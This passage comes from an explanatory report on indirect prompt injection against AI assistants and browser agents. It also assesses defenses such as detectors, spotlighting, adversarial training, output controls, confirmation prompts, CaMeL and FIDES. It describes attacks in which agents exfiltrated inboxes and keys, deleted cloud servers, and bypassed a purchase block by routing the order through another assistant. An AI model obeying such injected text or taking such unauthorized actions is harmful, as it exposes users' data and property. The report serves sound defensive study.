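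In a second attack, Atlas filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but OpenAI's code prevented it from pressing the final purchase button, regardless of the instructions on the page. This restriction did not cover orders placed through Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. After days of trying, the researchers had Atlas ask Rufus to place the order, and it did.

OpenAI acknowledged the report in February 2026 but did not issue a patch. Zenity Labs considers this fair because an agent that reads pages and acts on them has no single faulty line of code to correct. OpenAI had scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, days after the talk, and was moving browser work into ChatGPT.

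The attack on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, began with an email containing invisible text and a user who asked for a summary of recent mail. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that the attacker could then copy the inbox and share the user's whole Google Drive with another account. The attacker could also reset passwords elsewhere and have the agent pick up the verification codes from Gmail. Notebookcheck says this worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting, but Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* explains that the victim first approves a plan to read emails and help with Drive. The plan was described too vaguely to warn anyone, but the attack still needed the user's approval, so it isn't zero-click in the strict sense.

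A calendar invitation hijacked Perplexity's Comet browser, as one had hijacked Gemini a year earlier, but the Comet attack reached further. Comet opened files on the user's computer and took over an unlocked password manager. Perplexity blocked the file access, but the researchers bypassed its fix twice. In other tests, Gemini in Chrome deleted servers from a cloud account and Edge damaged a database. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five vendors issued fixes while others argued that the behavior was intended. Anthropic had classified the reports on Claude as "informative", and SecurityWeek described the Claude and Atlas issues as still unpatched in August.

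### Demonstrations, attempts and confirmed harm

The Copilot Studio, Einstein, Cursor, Gemini and browser attacks were all demonstrations by researchers, and nobody has reported criminals using EchoLeak or ReLeak. In August 2025, Google told SecurityWeek that attackers rarely used prompt injection in practice. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) describes the browser flaws as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property", but the event it covers was a conference talk by Zenity.

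In 2026, the security firm Tenet planted fake bug reports in Sentry, a service that collects software errors and that developers connect to their coding assistants. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, assistants at more than 100 organizations ran the firm's harmless test code. Unlike Zenity's replica agent, these assistants were in real use at companies, so the result shows that ordinary settings let injected instructions through. Sentry responded by filtering the specific text that Tenet had used.

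Zenity found that criminals had also planted malicious instructions in skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel where developers download "skills", files of instructions that teach an AI agent a task. The attackers copied legitimate skills and left the copies clean until they had built up a good record. They then added instructions to search developers' computers for passwords and access keys and send them out. The affected family of skills had over a million installs when Vercel and GitHub removed it, within hours of Zenity's disclosure. That total isn't a count of agents that ran the malicious version, and Zenity gives no number of stolen keys, so the campaign is firm evidence only of an attempt. Unlike the email and calendar attacks, it required each developer to install a skill.

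## Patches and defenses, and how well they hold

Microsoft's patch stopped EchoLeak in May 2025, but the team that found EchoLeak took data out of Copilot by three other routes in 2026. A patch like this closes a reported route but doesn't change how the model reads outside text, so an attacker who finds another route can attack again.

A defense against the whole class of attacks must also stop malicious emails that nobody has written yet. Some defenses rely on a model or classifier to judge text correctly, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. Others use ordinary code to forbid an action regardless of the text. Microsoft uses both approaches. It marks and filters outside text, asks users for consent, and blocks known methods of data exfiltration.

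### Detecting and marking outside text

Besides Copilot's XPIA classifier, Microsoft offers developers a detector called Prompt Shields, which it says filters malicious instructions out of documents, web pages and emails (Microsoft, 2025). A company can add a detector without changing the model, but a strict detector also blocks some ordinary mail.

Spotlighting marks outside text instead of removing it. Microsoft traces the method to a March 2024 paper by its researchers. The software might put an unpredictable marker around an email or insert a special character between its words, and the developer's instructions tell the model not to obey marked text. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, object that attackers can include their own markers. An unpredictable marker makes that harder, but the defense still depends on the model giving the developer's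 instructions more weight than the attacker's, which nothing guarantees.

*Grok chat history leak* (Adversa AI, 2026) describes an attack on xAI's assistant, Grok, that placed encrypted instructions in a web page. Filters that scan text without running code could not read them. When a user asked Grok to summarize the page, it decrypted the instructions with its own code tool and followed them. Adversa argues that the model trusted them more because they arrived as its own tool's output. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the attack could take the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history.

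Adversa AI reported the data theft to xAI in June 2026 and could still reproduce it on August 19. The same technique got Gemini to produce content it normally refuses to write, but it did not steal data, and its success rate fell sharply over the summer. Scanning the decrypted text would have given a filter another chance to detect the attack. Adversa recommends a broader fix, in which software records that text came from an outside page, even after decryption, and restricts what tools may do with it.

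### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defense on a fixed set of old attacks, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers who adapted in this way. The developers of most of these defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

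For the automated attacks, a program generated a batch of malicious texts, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the most successful texts. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model itself, rewarding it for progress. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defenses by hand.

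Two of the 12 defenses were meant to stop users from obtaining forbidden content. The other ten dealt with prompt injection:

| Defense | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
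| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect malicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects malicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares the assistant's actions with a second run that lacks the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

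Several of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent encounters planted instructions while doing office tasks such as handling email. In AgentDojo, old attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time. One successful new attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which didn't help because the attack appeared to serve that request. Similarly, the detectors missed many malicious texts because the texts read like office procedure.

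The rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers tested different defenses on different tasks. The attackers also had the advantage of ample computing power, and the automated attack on the detectors could see each detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing Copilot could not. But an attacker can practice on their own copy of a product, as the ReLeak team's AI agents did, and the human competitors broke every defense they faced with limited information. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

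### Training models to ignore injected instructions

StruQ and MetaSecAlign failed partly because they trained models on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on attacks had given image-recognition models real protection only when new attacks were generated against the model throughout its training. Even then, the protection covered only the kinds of attack used.

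OpenAI has since trained its models against an automated attacker, GPT-Red. It tested GPT-Red against an older model, GPT-5.1, on a copy of the attack scenarios from a public competition it had co-organized (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people did better on a selection of their tests, succeeding in every case while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The two comparisons used different models and rules, but automated attackers have become much more useful, both to developers training models and to criminals.

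OpenAI used this training on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers had up to 15 attempts at each scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

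That is a large improvement on a hard test, but Gray Swan drew its 1,810 attacks from competitions held earlier in the year, before Astra's release. Someone who wrote new attacks for Astra and revised them after each failure would probably succeed more often.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It also reports a weakness, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies as injections in text that users paste in themselves. Training a model to resist these is hard because a pasted email arrives in the same message as the user's own request, which the model is supposed to obey. A model that ignored every instruction in pasted text would also be useless to someone who wanted help with a pasted to-do list.

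### What a low success rate means over many attempts

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A defense that stops 99 out of 100 attempts would therefore probably fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

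Real attempts are not independent, and assuming that they are can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the others. Its average success rate is 1%, but repeating it 100 times in each scenario still breaks only one of them. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, can improve the odds on later attempts.

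The simple formula for repeated attacks, which treats each attempt as independent, can be far off. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, operated a computer's graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have had an 86% chance of success after ten. The measured rate was only 78.6% after 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed. A single success rate for a model is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also gives the setting and the number of attempts.

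### Controlling what leaves

Output controls are meant to keep data from leaking even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Software can remove links and images from an answer, check the addresses the assistant opens, or cut off a code tool's network access. These controls don't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is. However, users lose some useful features, such as images from other sites and working links to sources.

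The controls in EchoLeak, AgentFlayer and ReLeak failed because they missed a way of writing an address, trusted a service that the attacker could use, or did not cover a route by which data could leave. Engineers can fix each of these mistakes permanently, which is harder to do with a classifier's mistakes. But they have to find every such route, and each new assistant feature can add one.

### Asking the user first

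Google described its layered defenses for Gemini in June 2025. Classifiers check emails and files for malicious instructions, and Google adds reminders around outside text that the model should keep to the user's task. Gemini doesn't display images from external URLs, and it removes suspicious links. Users must confirm some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. Google also notifies users when it blocks an attack.

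Asking the user for confirmation would interrupt the calendar attacks by Nassi and colleagues if the question names the action. Those attacks were triggered when the user said "thanks", so a system that accepted any friendly reply as approval would not have stopped them. Ordinary software must also decide when to ask, because an injected instruction can tell the model not to, as happened with the Atlas browser.

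OpenAI has measured the effect of a policy that tells the model when to ask. Its tests put models in workplace software with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. OpenAI reports that the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% and its rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra made fewer mistakes without the policy, and its overall rate of harmful outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, with no improvement in data exfiltration. The tests mostly measure how carefully a model handles unclear requests, so they don't measure how often the policy would withstand an attacker trying to defeat it.

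Each question also takes some of the user's attention, and people who see many of them start to approve without reading. When a question is vague, like the plan in the attack on Claude in Chrome, even a careful reader has little information for deciding whether to approve it.

### CaMeL and information-flow control

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposed CaMeL, a system that doesn't need to recognize an attack. Five of CaMeL's designers also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose 12 targets did not include the system.

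Suppose Anna, the steel buyer, asks her assistant to send the delivery schedule in her supplier's latest email to Piotr in the warehouse. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

1. A planning model reads Anna's request and a list of tools, but no email. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's latest email, extracts the schedule, looks up Piotr's address and sends him the schedule.
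2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line and fetches the email.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the schedule. The planning model never sees this text.
4. The software labels each piece of data with its source and with the people who may read it. The schedule came from an outside email, and Piotr's address came from Anna's contacts.
5. Before sending anything, the software checks the labels against the company's rules. It might allow a message to an address from Anna's contacts, but stop and ask her about an address that came from the supplier's email.

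If the supplier's email contains a hidden request for Anna's price limit, the second model may try to follow it. But that model can't search the mailbox, and the program doesn't search it either. The attacker can still make the model return a false schedule, which Piotr would then receive. CaMeL protects the choice of actions and the movement of data, but it can't ensure that an outsider's text is accurate.

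Anna's earlier request for a summary of the week's mail is harder to protect. The second model might read the false supplier's email together with the price limit, and put that limit in an image's address. The labels would show that the summary contains internal data, but they would prevent the theft only if the company's rules treated loading an outside image as sending data to a stranger.

The first version of the CaMeL paper, in March 2025, reported that the system completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in place. A later version reported 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The remaining gap is one drawback of the design. CaMeL has particular trouble when the right action depends on what an email says, as when Anna asks her assistant to do whatever a colleague's message requests. The planning model can't write those steps without reading the message.

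*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. It gives data one label for trustworthiness and another for confidentiality. Once an outside email enters the planning model's context, FIDES treats the model's next decisions as untrusted and can block it from using sensitive tools.

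If that happened after every email, the assistant could soon do very little. To avoid this, FIDES can keep the email out of the planning model's context and have a separate model answer a narrow question about it, such as whether the delivery is late. The planning model in FIDES chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, instead of writing the whole program in advance as in CaMeL.

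Such a system could detect what Aim Labs called an LLM scope violation. The labels and rules are hard to get right, though. Software can easily label an email by its sender's address, but it may have no record that an employee copied half of an internal report from a supplier's website. If it labels that report as trusted, any attacker's text in the copied half will be treated as trusted too.

### What administrators can change

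Companies that use these assistants can't redesign them, but they can limit what an attacker could reach. Microsoft advises these companies to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to contain it.

Companies can keep outside email out of Copilot's searches, but Copilot then can't find mail from customers and suppliers, which many companies would consider too great a loss. Microsoft calls this a "fundamental trade-off." A company could instead exclude outside mail only for staff who handle especially sensitive data.

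OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, introduced in February 2026, limits ChatGPT's contact with outside systems for people at high risk of attack. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live request that could carry data to an attacker's server. The mode also turns off some other features, and administrators can choose which connected apps remain available and what they may do. Instructions in a stored page can still distort an answer, and any app that can send data out could still leak it.

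Removing unused permissions is a comparatively easy defense. Arntz advises users to review which services an assistant can reach, particularly email, cloud storage and code. Administrators can also restrict the tools of agents that act on their own, for example by limiting which addresses an agent can email.

Companies can also buy protection from security firms that find these flaws, such as Cato, Zenity, Varonis, Radware and Adversa. These firms gain when customers are worried, but Microsoft and OpenAI have confirmed several of their attacks by patching them. Claims that a product blocks such attacks need separate evidence. Adaptive attacks have beaten detectors including Google's Model Armor, a commercial product, so buyers should ask how a product performed against attackers who knew it was there and had many attempts.
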